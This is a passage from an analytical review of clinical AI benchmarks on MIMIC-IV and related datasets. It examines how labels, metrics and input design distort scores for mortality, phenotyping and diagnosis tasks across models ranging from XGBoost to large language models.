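A model that ranked everyone who died below everyone who was readmitted, and otherwise ranked patients at random, would score 0.66. Conventional models can learn this pattern from their training labels, so much of their lead on readmission may come from predicting who will die. Limiting the test to patients who left hospital alive would fix this, and would better match the prediction a doctor needs when planning a discharge.

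### Adding causal features

REACT-LLM's main purpose was to test whether language models predict better when their input contains only causes of the outcome. The researchers used three causal discovery algorithms, which search data for patterns suggesting that one variable affects another. They ran each algorithm five times for each outcome and gave the language models only the features that appeared in more than two runs.

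This often lowered the scores, most of all with an algorithm called DirectLiNGAM. The other two, CORL and GES, each slightly improved the scores of three of the six models tested. The researchers then asked the language models to edit the lists or write their own. Gemini-2-Pro's average AUROC on MIMIC-IV was 0.645 with all features, 0.642 with an edited GES list and 0.645 with its own list. Qwen3-8b's rose from 0.639 to 0.654 with an edited list. These differences are too small to rely on, especially as the algorithms ran on the full dataset, which includes the test patients.

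The disappointing result is less surprising because a good predictor need not be a cause. A high lactate predicts death mainly because it is a sign of poor circulation, so a list of causes might leave it out. Causal features would be more useful for deciding what to treat, but AUROC doesn't measure that. Nobody knows the true causal structure of these data, so the researchers could not check whether the algorithms had found real causes.

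### What clinical words add

A fine-tuned language model can beat conventional models on structured data. Gupta and colleagues trained Mistral-7B in two stages on records written out in words. It first learned to predict the next token in unlabelled patient histories, and then learned to predict each outcome from labelled cases. The table compares its AUROCs with those of other approaches, including a small transformer, which is a neural network that reads a sequence of clinical codes.

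| Model | Death in intensive care | Readmission to intensive care | Death in hospital | Readmission to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.817 | 0.713 | 0.868 | 0.742 |
| Small transformer, codes | 0.866 | 0.773 | 0.911 | 0.765 |
| Mistral-7B, trained on words | 0.887 | 0.794 | 0.932 | 0.775 |
| Mistral-7B, trained on codes | 0.772 | 0.703 | 0.871 | 0.766 |
| Mistral-7B, zero-shot | 0.559 | 0.539 | 0.627 | 0.528 |

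The trained model beats XGBoost by 3 to 8 points, but XGBoost was given only a count of how often each code appeared, which discards the order of events and apparently the measured values. Gupta and colleagues found in their own experiments that these values matter. An XGBoost model given the latest blood pressure and lactate might close part of the gap.

The words also helped less than the results for Mistral-7B alone suggest. In predicting death in intensive care, Mistral-7B scored 11.5 points lower with codes than with words, but the small transformer also used codes and scored only 2.1 points below the version of Mistral-7B trained on words. The 11.5-point gap apparently also reflects the difficulty a large language model has in learning thousands of new symbols from scratch. In predicting readmission to hospital, the words added only about a point over either model that used codes.

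There is still a good argument for using words instead of codes, because hospitals use different codes for the same condition and a model that reads descriptions needs less code conversion when it is moved to a new hospital. Gupta and colleagues tested only MIMIC-IV, so it is unknown whether the advantage holds at other hospitals.

### Outcomes that depend on treatment

A recorded death depends on what doctors and families decided as well as on the patient's illness. For example, the family and doctors of a patient with a severe brain injury may agree that she would not want to live on a ventilator. They withdraw it, and she dies within hours. If her family had chosen to continue, she might have survived for weeks or left the hospital alive, and her label might have been "survived" instead of "died".

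A model trained on such cases partly learns which patients doctors stop treating. If doctors were too pessimistic about some group, the model will give that group a high risk, and its AUROC will look good because those patients did die. If doctors then rely on the model when deciding whether to continue treatment, its predictions can contribute to the deaths that seem to confirm them. A comfort care order written before the cut-off time is legitimate input, but it makes death easy to predict. A benchmark could report results without these patients to show how well a model does when doctors have not yet decided whether to continue treatment.

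Successful treatment distorts the label in the opposite direction, because the label measures risk under the care that this hospital usually gives. The invented man with the bile duct infection received an antibiotic two hours after he arrived and went home a week later. A model that gave him a high risk of death at triage would lose points, although he might well have died without the drug.

Other outcomes depend even more on decisions. A transfer to intensive care requires a doctor's judgement and a free bed. A patient who is ready to leave may stay longer while waiting for a place in a nursing home. A model that predicts these events well has learned how the hospital works. Its predictions are useful for planning beds but don't measure how ill a patient is.

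### When a good ranking does not help

AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, but the patients at highest risk may not be the ones doctors can help. For example, a patient with untreatable cancer may have a 95% risk of death, and an alarm would change nothing. Another patient may have a 15% risk from internal bleeding that nobody has noticed, and a scan could save them. A model that ranks the first patient above the second is correct, even though only an alarm for the second would be useful.

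A model that ranks patients well can also raise many false alarms. Five clinicians reviewed the reasoning of ClinicRealm's best language models on 100 randomly chosen test cases, which covered predictions of death and readmission from both notes and structured data. Zhu and colleagues counted 75 patients for whom the models had predicted the outcome, and 60 of those predictions were false, giving a precision of 0.20. The models missed only one patient who had the outcome.

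CAREBench reports the opposite failure. A random forest, another method based on decision trees, had an AUROC of 0.81 for death within 12 hours but an F1 of zero at a threshold of 0.5. It ranked patients fairly well but identified none of the deaths, presumably because it gave almost nobody a risk above 50%. A different threshold could improve both results without changing the model.

### Risks that jump from minute to minute

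A bedside model has to update its prediction as new results arrive. If its predicted risk jumps from 20% to 60% and back within half an hour for no clear reason, staff will stop trusting it. AUROC can't detect these swings in CAREBench because it uses only one prediction per patient.

Keoliya and colleagues therefore measured how fast each model's risk changes around the time of the prediction. For every pair of times *t* and *t*′ up to ten minutes apart, they divided the change in risk by the time between them, and then took the average:

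> stability score = average of |risk at *t* − risk at *t*′| / |*t* − *t*′|

The benchmark has six tasks, two of them from MIMIC-IV. One is to predict within six hours whether an emergency patient will go to intensive care, and the other is to predict death within 12 hours. The measure of steadiness divides the change in a prediction by the hours elapsed, so lower values mean steadier predictions. For example, a rise from 0.30 at 14:00 to 0.50 at 14:10 counts as 0.20 divided by one-sixth, or 1.2.

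| Model | Transfer: AUROC | Transfer: AUPRC | Transfer: stability | Death: AUROC | Death: AUPRC | Death: stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.887 | 0.787 | 0.0006 | 0.812 | 0.328 | 0.0104 |
| GPT-2 | 0.888 | 0.535 | 0.0632 | 0.760 | 0.380 | 0.0320 |
| GPT-2, forecasting version | 0.860 | 0.460 | 0.0001 | 0.711 | 0.363 | 0.0001 |
| Qwen3-32B, zero-shot | 0.752 | 0.557 | 1.3675 | 0.861 | 0.585 | 0.3035 |

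GPT-2 here is a small model that Keoliya and colleagues trained on the records. On transfers to intensive care, its AUROC is almost identical to XGBoost's, but its predicted risks changed about 100 times as fast and its AUPRC is much lower. Comparing the models by AUROC alone would miss both differences.

XGBoost's predictions are steady largely because its input consists of summary statistics for 30 common measurements, and one new reading barely changes an average. Qwen3-32B reads the record as text and reasons about it before outputting a risk estimate, and every new measurement can change that reasoning. It was the least steady model on all six tasks, but the most accurate at predicting death, with no training on the task. Part of that lead may come from the radiology reports, which the tree-based models did not receive.

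Steady predictions are of little use by themselves, since a model that always gave every patient a 10% risk would get a perfect score of zero. The forecasting version of GPT-2, which predicts the next events in the record before estimating the risk, scores close to zero on both tasks but has the lowest AUROC for death. The score also depends on how often staff take measurements, so it is hard to compare across datasets.

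Most importantly, the measure doesn't distinguish a random jump from a justified one. When the invented man's high lactate came back at 14:45, a good model should have raised his risk at once, but the stability score would have penalized the model for doing so. Keoliya and colleagues suggest adjusting the score for real changes in the patient's condition. Someone would then have to decide which new results justify a jump, perhaps a panel of doctors reviewing the same records minute by minute.

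## Testing phenotyping

Researchers use "phenotyping" for three different tasks, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. The first is to predict which of 25 groups of conditions a patient has from measurements taken during an intensive-care stay, often only in the first 24 hours. The second is to find the conditions stated or implied in a note. The third is to write or apply a rule that selects patients for a study, such as everyone who went on a ventilator after a breathing mask had failed.

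### How billing codes become 25 labels

Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced the 25-label task on MIMIC-III. Their program maps each ICD-9 code from an admission to a category in the Clinical Classifications Software, an American system that merges thousands of codes into broad disease groups. The program keeps 25 categories: 12 acute conditions such as shock, eight chronic ones such as high blood pressure, and five mixed ones such as heart failure. Every patient gets a yes or no for each category.

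The codes have no timestamps, which is partly why *Multitask learning and benchmarking with clinical time series data* gives its model the entire intensive-care stay. Later papers often shorten the input. *CTPD* (2024) uses only the first 24 hours, because an early diagnosis is more useful to doctors, but the labels still cover the whole admission. If a patient catches pneumonia on the sixth day, the correct answer is "yes", although nothing in the first day's data could show it. The 24-hour task therefore mixes diagnosis with forecasting, and the two can't be separated using the codes.

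MIMIC-IV contains both ICD-9 and ICD-10 codes, which adds a further complication. *MedFuse* (2022) converts the ICD-10 codes back to ICD-9 before grouping them. *LLM4EHR* uses a revised set of categories, which splits some of the old ones, such as acute cerebrovascular disease (mainly strokes), into narrower types. Two papers can report results on "the 25 phenotypes" but have different labels for the same patient.

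Some of the conditions are hard to detect from bedside measurements. The best network in the original benchmark had an AUROC of 0.91 for acute cerebrovascular disease but only 0.68 for ordinary high blood pressure, the most common of the 25 conditions. Blood pressure in intensive care depends heavily on drugs and the acute illness, so a reading of 110 is a poor guide to the patient's blood pressure at home.

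### A correct answer marked wrong

Suppose the invented man with the bile duct infection has a creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL when he enters intensive care and 1.4 mg/dL the next morning. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. *Association of different serum creatinine trajectories with 28-day mortality* applies the international KDIGO criteria to MIMIC-IV. These criteria define acute kidney injury as a rise in creatinine of at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours or at least 50% within seven days. The man's rise of 0.4 mg/dL meets the first criterion.

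His doctors give him fluids and his creatinine returns to normal. The discharge summary mentions the creatinine but doesn't name a kidney injury, and coders aren't allowed to infer one. His codes map to two of the 25 labels, septicaemia and shock.

| Model's answer | F1 against the codes | F1 with kidney injury counted as present |
|---|---|---|
| Septicaemia, shock, kidney injury | 0.80 | 1.00 |
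| Septicaemia, shock | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The model that overlooked the kidney injury gets the perfect score.

This kind of omission is common. *Optimizing administrative datasets to examine acute kidney injury*, a statement by an expert workgroup, cites a review of American and Canadian data from 1987 to 2004 in which codes identified a median of 29% of patients with kidney injury (range 15% to 81%). Codes missed an even larger share in *Validation of Recorded Diagnoses of Acute Kidney Injury Among Surgical Patients*, a Japanese study in which 663 of 7,374 patients met the creatinine criteria and only 35 had the code. When the code is present, it is usually right. *The accuracy of diagnostic coding for acute kidney injury in England* reports that 95% of coded patients at one English hospital met the criteria.

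Missed diagnosis codes can lower a model's score even when it classifies every patient correctly. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have kidney injury, and that coders record it in 30% of those patients and wrongly in 1% of the others. A model that identifies exactly the right 200 would match 60 of the 68 coded patients, and its F1 against the codes would be 0.45. If coders recorded 80% of the cases, its F1 would be 0.87.

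None of these studies used MIMIC-IV, whose coders may be more thorough. Coders recorded acute kidney failure often in the MIMIC-III benchmark, where 21% of intensive-care stays have the label. The laboratory criteria are also open to dispute, because three-quarters of the Japanese cases were of the mildest stage. A doctor who leaves a small, brief rise in creatinine out of the summary may have judged that it didn't matter. The codes mostly reflect what the hospital considered worth treating and billing.

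### Language models on the 25 labels

The most recent result on the 24-hour task comes from *From Token to Token Pair*, in which Zhu and colleagues tested ways to shorten the record. Their method, MedTPE, merges pairs of tokens. It shortened the text by 30% and raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's F1 from 0.201 to 0.218 on 3,420 test cases. LLMLingua2, which deletes tokens it rates as unimportant, shortened the text by the same amount but lowered F1 to 0.020. Much of this drop occurred because only 40% of the model's answers followed the required format.

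MedTPE improved the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B and more than halved its running time, but it lowered the F1 of the three larger Qwen2.5 models by 0.005 to 0.015. Using a larger model hardly helped either, since the version with 32 billion parameters scored 0.205 on the original text.

The comparison shows which shortening method is best, but it includes no model trained on the labels. *Cross-Representation Benchmarking in Time-Series Electronic Health Records for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), from the same Oxford group, includes such a model, which also predicts the 25 labels on MIMIC-IV.

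| Model | Training on the task | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, counts of recorded events | Full training set | 0.600 |
| Transformer, hourly measurements | Full training set | 0.401 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, record as text | None | 0.256 |
| XGBoost, counts of recorded events | 16 examples | 0.250 |
| Qwen3-8B, record as text | None | 0.182 |

A model that answered "yes" to all 25 conditions for every patient would have an F1 score of about 0.27, based on how common each condition is in the MIMIC-III benchmark. Every language model in both papers scores lower. F1 favors guessing "yes" when a condition is fairly common, so a model with some skill can score below this baseline if it rarely answers "yes". The scores therefore give no evidence that the models can identify these conditions, but they don't rule it out.

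Part of XGBoost's lead must come from learning how this hospital assigns codes. XGBoost also receives every type of recorded event, whereas the transformer's input leaves out rarely measured items. The language models all have 32 billion parameters or fewer, and Zhu and colleagues capped the models' input at 8,192 tokens, although the average MIMIC-IV record in their data has more than 13,000. These figures are therefore not a sound basis for judging the best current models.

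### Conditions stated or implied in notes

Reading a note is closer to what language models do well. *MedicalBench* (Yang, Lyng and colleagues, 2026) is a deliberately difficult test built from MIMIC-IV discharge summaries. It has 823 pairs of a note and a medical concept, and the model must decide whether the note supports the concept. For the positive cases, the researchers looked for codes that the hospital had assigned but that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and o3, had both called unrelated to the note. For the negatives, they chose common concepts or ones easily confused with something in the note. Two annotators with medical training then judged each pair, and another expert checked the result.

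GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had the highest F1, 0.62. GPT-5 scored 0.56 and o3 scored 0.45. These scores are a poor guide to performance on ordinary notes, because the test leaves out the positive cases that were easy for the two older models. Since o3 had rejected the positives during selection, its score also suggests that it gave a different answer on many of them when asked again.

A trivial baseline scores high on this task too. Of the 823 pairs, 352 are positive, so answering "yes" every time would give an F1 of 0.60. Comparing F1 scores alone understates the two leading models, whose precision is above 0.60, compared with 0.43 for the baseline. Still, GPT-5's F1 was lower than the baseline's, which doesn't depend on the note at all.

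In one case, the concept was kidney failure and the note listed calcium acetate, valganciclovir and furosemide without naming the disease. GPT-5 answered that the note was unrelated to the concept. The experts disagreed, because doctors give calcium acetate to dialysis patients to bind phosphate, and the other two drugs are also consistent with kidney failure. A hospital coder, however, would need a doctor to have written the diagnosis down, so the right answer for phenotyping can be wrong for coding.

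Prompt wording had a large effect. The standard prompt told the model to consider implied evidence, such as a low haemoglobin for anaemia. Without this instruction, GPT-5's F1 fell from 0.56 to 0.33. Adding sentences that spelled out the evidence raised it to 0.72, but a cue such as "low hemoglobin level, which indicates anemia" nearly states the answer.

*Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, November 2026) tested 46 models on 380 ordinary notes, asking whether each patient had each of 29 conditions. Of these, 200 are discharge notes from Beth Israel Deaconess, taken from MIMIC-IV. The other 180, from outside MIMIC, are admission notes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland.

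Llama 3.3 70B had the highest F1, 72.5%, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several others within the margin of error. The best models tended to miss conditions more often than they reported ones that weren't there. GPT-4 had a precision of 83% and a recall of 61%. A tiny Qwen model that answered "yes" to almost everything scored only 26% on this test, so 72% here is a much stronger result than 62% on MedicalBench, even though the models here are older, dating from 2025 or earlier despite the paper's later date.

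The treatment of missing answers also mattered for a few models. Mukherjee and colleagues dropped questions that a model did not answer clearly. One Qwen model left 65% of the questions unanswered, and its F1 would fall from 58.7% to 5.4% if these counted as mistakes.

The human labels are the weak point. A medical student labelled all the NIH notes and a first-year radiology resident labelled all the MIMIC notes, with a senior radiologist supervising and spot-checking. No two people labelled the same note independently, so their rate of agreement is unknown. The resident found peptic ulcer disease in 47 of the 200 MIMIC notes, while the student found it in 8 of the 180 NIH notes. The patients differ, but the resident may also have applied the label more broadly, for instance by counting anyone on a drug that reduces stomach acid. If so, a model that applied the label more strictly would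 have lower recall even if it made no errors in interpreting the notes.

### What a research phenotype requires

Researchers comparing treatments for respiratory failure need to know more than the diagnosis. In *SHREC*, Pungitore, Yadav and colleagues (2025) tested language models on a rule that sorts patients by which of three types of breathing support they received and in what order. The three types are a ventilator with a tube in the windpipe, a mask that pushes air in under pressure, and high-flow oxygen through the nose. The data come from eICU, an intensive-care database separate from MIMIC-IV.

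The rule keeps only adults' first stays. To count a patient as ventilated, it requires at least two records of ventilator use and a drug given around the time the tube was inserted. It ignores mask or nasal oxygen records that fall between ventilator records. It then places each patient in one of eight groups, such as "mask, then ventilator". All these details change who enters the study. Without the drug requirement, for example, a mistaken chart entry or two could put a patient in the ventilator group.

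The best model, Mistral Small, had an average AUROC of 0.853 for patients with one treatment or none, and 0.604 for those with a sequence of treatments. Even the higher score makes the model look more useful than it is, because Mistral placed 33,537 patients in the ventilator-only group, twice as many as the reference rule did, and only about 45% of them belonged there. It found about 3% of the patients who had moved from nasal oxygen to a ventilator.

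Pungitore and colleagues suspect that working out the order was too complex for these models. The input probably contributed, because it listed each distinct entry once, at its first appearance. A model couldn't count two identical records or see that a patient had gone back to an earlier treatment. The reference was a program, and experts had checked only 5% of its results by hand.

Before applying such a rule, someone must decide which entries in the database refer to each treatment. Three experts had spent about six months reviewing 83,289 of them. An earlier paper, *PHEONA* (Pungitore, Yadav and Subbian, 2025), set out how to judge whether a language model could take over this work. Besides accuracy, it measured the time it takes to write a working prompt, whether answers stay the same when the prompt changes slightly, and whether the model invents facts. Four models had AUROCs of at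 least 0.99 on a random sample of 100 entries, but three of them scored between 0.79 and 0.90 on the full set. Relevant entries are so rare that the small sample probably contained only a few.

Writing the phenotyping rule is even harder. Pungitore and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 wrote database queries to find patients with diabetes, dementia or an underactive thyroid, and experts had to correct the queries substantially.

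### Billing codes or chart review

Billing codes provide labels for tens of thousands of stays with almost no extra work. Chart review produced 823 judgements for MedicalBench and about 11,000 for the 380 notes. The larger test gives a more precise score, but adding cases doesn't correct a consistent error in the labels. If coders leave out mild kidney injury, a test with a million patients will still penalise every model that reports it. It will also favour models trained on the codes, since they learn to leave out the same conditions.

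Chart review can correct such errors only if the reviewers agree on what counts. MedicalBench had someone resolve disagreements and excluded pairs that remained unclear. This makes the labels cleaner but removes some cases on which competent clinicians differ. A reviewer who reads only the discharge summary will also miss whatever its author left out.

For conditions defined by a measurement, such as kidney injury, a program can apply the laboratory criteria to every patient. This takes little effort and avoids the coders' omissions, but it doesn't work for depression or for an illness that nobody tested for.

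PHEONA offers another compromise, quasi-accuracy, in which an expert reviews the model's apparent false positives and counts those that are actually right. This would credit the model that spotted the hypothetical patient's kidney injury. But the review can only raise a score, because nobody looks for conditions that both the model and the reference missed. A fairer version would also review a random sample of cases where the model and the reference agree. Two clinicians would judge each chart separately, and the paper would report how often they differed. Codes would still be good enough for training a model or comparing two versions of it, and the reviewed sample would show how often its answers are right.

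## Testing diagnosis and treatment decisions

To diagnose a patient, a doctor has to think of possible illnesses, choose tests, interpret the results and decide when there is enough evidence to stop. Most benchmarks leave only some of these steps to the model. In the simplest design, the model picks one of a few listed answers. In the most demanding one, it starts from a short history, orders tests and decides when to give a diagnosis. These tasks differ in difficulty, so the same score can reflect more skill on one than on another.

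### Multiple choice in EHRBench

In *EHRBench*, Xie, Han and colleagues (2026) used an automated process to build 960,067 questions from the diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions of hospital stays. About 259,000 come from MIMIC-IV, and the rest from MIMIC-III and a private database at Emory Healthcare.

A medical language model read the record of each stay and picked out pairs of events that seemed linked, such as high blood sugar and insulin. A program then looked up each pair in SemMedDB, a database of relations that software has extracted from the abstracts of medical papers. The program kept a pair only if the database had evidence for the link and none against it. Of 465,748 candidate pairs, 62,786 became question templates. Each template yields up to 16 questions, which differ in wording, format, or the number and order of the options. The benchmark therefore tests at most about 63,000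 different links, 16,953 of them from MIMIC-IV.

One example describes a patient with a tracheostomy (a breathing opening in the neck) and high blood sugar. The model must choose which treatment the patient probably received from magnesium sulfate, insulin, ceftriaxone and furosemide. The table shows accuracy on the three kinds of question across all three databases. Guessing would be right about 21% of the time.

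| Question | Average of 31 models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which treatment did the patient probably receive? | 69.3% | 80.1% |
| Which other diagnosis did the patient probably have? | 55.0% | 72.0% |
| Which diagnosis will the next stay probably bring? | 46.7% | 60.6% |

GPT-5.2 was the best model overall, with 70.9%. Its accuracy fell from 75.4% with four options to 66.8% with six.

### What the options and links make easy

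The insulin question requires little clinical judgement, because the scenario includes the problem that the answer treats. Every scenario has only three recorded events, including the one linked to the answer. A doctor would have to find that event among hundreds of others and then decide whether it needed treatment.

The wrong options make the question easier still. Xie and colleagues removed any that SemMedDB links to the patient's problem, to make sure that only one answer is right. This is sensible for scoring, but it removes the choices that doctors find hard. If a patient has a bile duct infection, the difficult decision is which of several suitable antibiotics to give. The filter would delete every antibiotic except the correct answer and leave drugs for unrelated conditions.

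The links are inferences, since MIMIC-IV doesn't record why drugs were prescribed. For example, insulin treats both high blood sugar and dangerously high potassium, so a patient with both may have received it for either. Requiring support from published papers removes many false links, but it also favours well-known pairs that a model could have learned from a textbook. When the team checked 225 rejected links by hand, about 24% were clinically plausible. The same gaps in the database could leave a reasonable treatment among the "wrong" options, making some questions unfairly hard.

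The diagnosis questions are even further from a doctor's task. The model receives some of the ICD codes from a hospital stay, but no symptoms or test results, and has to pick another code from the same stay. A high score shows that the model can identify illnesses that tend to occur together. That is useful, but it is weak evidence that the model could diagnose a patient who has just arrived.

### Matched pairs in SUP-MIMIC

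In a verification test, the model receives a patient's data and one possible diagnosis, and answers yes or no. In *SUP-MIMIC*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models this way on 200 diagnoses, using 448 measurements and other features for each intensive-care patient.

They also built two kinds of matched pairs. In the divergence task, two patients look alike but only one has the diagnosis. In the convergence task, two patients look different but both have it. To measure likeness, the researchers trained a random forest for each diagnosis and kept the 20 features it found most useful. The distance between two patients is the average difference across those features, after rescaling each one:

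> distance = (1/20) × Σ |difference between the patients on feature *f*|

A pair of patients counts as similar if its distance is below that of three-quarters of the pairs in which both patients have the diagnosis. The table compares GPT-4o's results with those of trivial strategies.

| Score | Always "yes" | Always "no" | Coin flip | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence, single patients | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
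| Divergence, both patients right | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Convergence, single patients | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Convergence, both patients right | 1.00 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Much of the drop from 0.68 to 0.37 occurs because getting two answers right is harder than getting one right, though Yu and colleagues interpret it as a sign of fragile reasoning. Across the tasks, GPT-4o gave the correct answer for 50% of patients with the diagnosis and 85% of those without it. If its errors were independent, it would get both patients right in about 43% of the divergence pairs (0.50 × 0.85).

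The two scores also show what kind of mistake GPT-4o made. A model that gives both patients in a divergence pair the same answer gets exactly one right. If both scores come from the same pairs, GPT-4o gave the same answer to both patients in about 62% of pairs, got both right in 37% and got both wrong in only about 1%. These shares are approximate, because the scores reported for another model, GLM-4.7, are impossible under that assumption. GPT-4o still seems to have been right in most pairs where it gave the patients different answers, and its main problem seems to have been that it said "no" too often.

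Another of the team's results supports this. GPT-4o also gave a confidence score for each answer, and the AUROC based on these scores was about 0.83 on all the tasks. Lowering the threshold for "yes" raised the share of sick patients it recognised from 52% to 65%.

The convergence task is less informative, since a model that always answered "yes" would get a perfect score. GPT-4o's score of 0.48 on the single-patient baseline is also odd. Its accuracy should lie between its success rates on patients with the diagnosis (0.50) and without it (0.85). A score near the lower rate suggests that nearly all the baseline patients had the diagnosis. If so, comparing the baseline with the divergence task reveals little about whether similar patients are harder to diagnose.

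### Whether the first 24 hours contain the answer

SUP-MIMIC's measurements stop 24 hours after the patient enters intensive care, but its labels are ICD codes for the whole stay, the same mismatch as in the 24-hour phenotyping task. Some of the apparent bias towards "no" may therefore come from patients whose illness began after the first day.

Other labels are hard to determine from measurements at any time. One of the 200 diagnoses is degeneration of the spine in the neck, which doctors normally confirm with a scan, but the model receives no imaging reports. DeepSeek-V3 predicted that an 85-year-old man had the condition, mainly because most people his age do. That is a reasonable basis for guessing that he has it, but not for predicting whether a coder recorded it.

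The inputs may also include information from after the cut-off. In one explanation, GPT-4o cites a field called "diagnosis_long_title1" as support for its answer, so a coded diagnosis seems to have been among the features. Another explanation describes a platelet count that rose from 34 to 496, which is very unlikely within a day. If the model reported its input correctly, some later measurements were probably included. Inputs from after the cut-off make the task too easy, and the published scores mix this effect with the opposite effect of labels from after the cut-off, which make the task too hard.

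Testing doctors on the same pairs would show how well the task can be done. Three physicians reviewed sample cases and agreed that the 448 features were enough for a reliable diagnosis. But the near-perfect agreement that Yu and colleagues report is about how the physicians classified the features, and doesn't measure how often they would have told two similar patients apart.

### Choosing from thousands of codes

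With open choice, the model has to generate the answers itself. In CLIBENCH, it lists a patient's diagnoses or the first procedures, laboratory tests and drugs to order. It can answer in ordinary words, and a program matches each answer to the code with the closest meaning. The table gives GPT-4o's F1 scores, in percent, at the broadest and most detailed levels that Ma and colleagues report.

| Decision | Average number of recorded answers | Broadest level | Most detailed level |
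|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 13 | 73.2 | 27.6 |
| Procedures | 2.4 | 29.8 | 0.7 |
| Laboratory tests | 47 | 99.9 | 17.2 |
| Drugs | 18 | 77.1 | 47.4 |

The 99.9 for laboratory tests is meaningless because almost any laboratory test falls into the same broadest category. The 17.2 is probably too low. Ordering one standard blood panel creates a separate record for each substance measured, which would explain the average of 47 tests per patient. If a model answers with the panel's name, the program matches it to a single code and counts the panel's other codes as missed.

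The low score for procedures is harder to discount, since it is only 29.8 even at the broadest level. Larger models did better on diagnoses and drugs, but not on procedures or laboratory orders. Ma and colleagues suggest that training texts contain less about procedures and test orders. Another likely reason is that these orders depend on local routine, such as which blood tests the hospital runs on every new patient, which general medical knowledge doesn't cover.

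The diagnosis task gives the model laboratory and radiology results from the entire stay, so it doesn't test early diagnosis. Even with these results, GPT-3.5 relied mostly on the text. Removing the admission record, which consists of sections from the discharge summary, lowered its F1 for full codes from 20.0 to 5.4, while removing the laboratory results lowered it by only 2.5 points. The text may contain clues that its author included with hindsight, and such clues made a large difference in the HINDAUDIT experiments. All of CLIBENCH's models date from 2024 or earlier, so its scores are a poor guide to current models.

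### Encoders and generative models in CliniBench

A second open-choice benchmark, *CliniBench* (Grundmann, Frick and colleagues, 2025), has a similar name but a narrower task. It tests whether models can predict discharge diagnoses from an "admission note", which is a discharge summary without the sections on what happened during and after the stay. *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration* (van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2021) introduced this task on MIMIC-III to simulate a newly admitted patient.

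The researchers shortened every ICD code to its first three characters. This puts all forms of acute appendicitis under K35, whether or not the appendix has burst, so a model doesn't have to predict how severe the disease will become. Every model had to give exactly 20 diagnoses. For a patient with ten codes, at most ten of those diagnoses can be correct, so even the best possible answers would have an average precision of only 56%.

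The table shows results in percent for patients from the whole hospital. Recall and F1 are macro averages.

| Model | Main diagnosis among the 20 | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTronS, fine-tuned encoder | 80.9 | 30.5 | 18.5 |
| GatorTronS with a separate threshold for each code | 65.2 | 28.6 | 26.0 |
| M2-BERT, fine-tuned encoder for long texts | 60.8 | 14.9 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct, zero-shot | 51.6 | 27.2 | 13.1 |
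| Qwen2-72B-Instruct with five similar patients | 53.0 | 25.3 | 17.6 |

Grundmann and colleagues conclude that encoder classifiers, except M2-BERT, consistently beat the 12 generative models. But the size of the lead depends on the measure. GatorTronS was about 29 points ahead of zero-shot Qwen2 at including the main diagnosis, but only about 3 points ahead on recall. This is probably because the encoders had learned from tens of thousands of this hospital's notes which diagnoses are common there. On rare codes, the generative models found more of the correct diagnoses than the encoders.

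The scoring also put the generative models at a disadvantage. They wrote diagnoses in words, and a program matched the words to codes and removed duplicates. If a model wrote "lung cancer", "lung carcinoma" and "cancer", it could use three of its 20 answers on one code. An encoder scores each code once, so it can't lose answers to duplicates.

Giving Qwen2 examples of similar patients and their diagnoses raised its F1, but random examples lowered its main-diagnosis score to about 42%. To estimate how much better examples could help, the researchers chose patients whose recorded codes were closest to the correct answer, which would not be available in practice. Even with these examples, Qwen2 included the main diagnosis for only 62.6% of patients.

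The result is good evidence that a hospital with plenty of labelled notes could have done better with a small trained model than with the open models of 2024. It doesn't show how commercial or newer models would do. The researchers left out commercial models because of MIMIC-IV's data use agreement, and in ClinicRealm, newer prompted models outscored encoders at predicting death from notes.

### Gathering information in MIMIC-CDM

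All the designs so far give the model its evidence at the start. *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) tests how models perform when they have to request it. In MIMIC-CDM, the paper's benchmark of four abdominal conditions, the model starts with the patient's history and can request a physical examination, laboratory tests and imaging before it gives a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

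| Model | Accuracy with all the information | Accuracy when it had to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% |
| OASST | 67.8% | 54.9% |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% |

These three models, all based on Llama 2, are far out of date, but the benchmark remains important because it shows that the same model can score 11 to 13 points lower on the same patients when it has to choose which evidence to request. WizardLM requested a physical examination for only 64% of patients, although every guideline recommends one. The models also often gave a diagnosis without requesting a scan.

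Some of the failures were very basic. The researchers gave the models laboratory results with their normal ranges and asked whether each was low, normal or high. Llama 2 Chat classified only 26.5% of the low results correctly. The models also made frequent formatting errors and tried to use tools that didn't exist. A model with these problems would score badly even if it knew a lot about abdominal pain.

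Four hospital doctors diagnosed 80 of the patients with all the information in front of them. The doctors training in Germany averaged 87.5%, and a more senior American doctor scored 92.5%. The models' averages were 16 to 25 points below the doctors'. The doctors did not take the harder test, so there is no human score to compare with the models' 45% to 55% in the last column. Doctors might also do worse on that test, where they could learn about a patient only by typing requests.

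Appendicitis was the easiest of the four conditions for every model. In 83% of those cases, the radiologist's report stated that the appendix was dilated, enlarged or filled with fluid. After requesting the scan, a model mostly needed to repeat the radiologist's findings. These cases therefore tested whether a model knew which report to request more than whether it could interpret conflicting evidence.

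### Orders for tests that nobody did

An agent may order a test that the real patient never had. The record has no result for that test, so the benchmark's makers have to decide what the agent receives, and their choice can affect the diagnosis.

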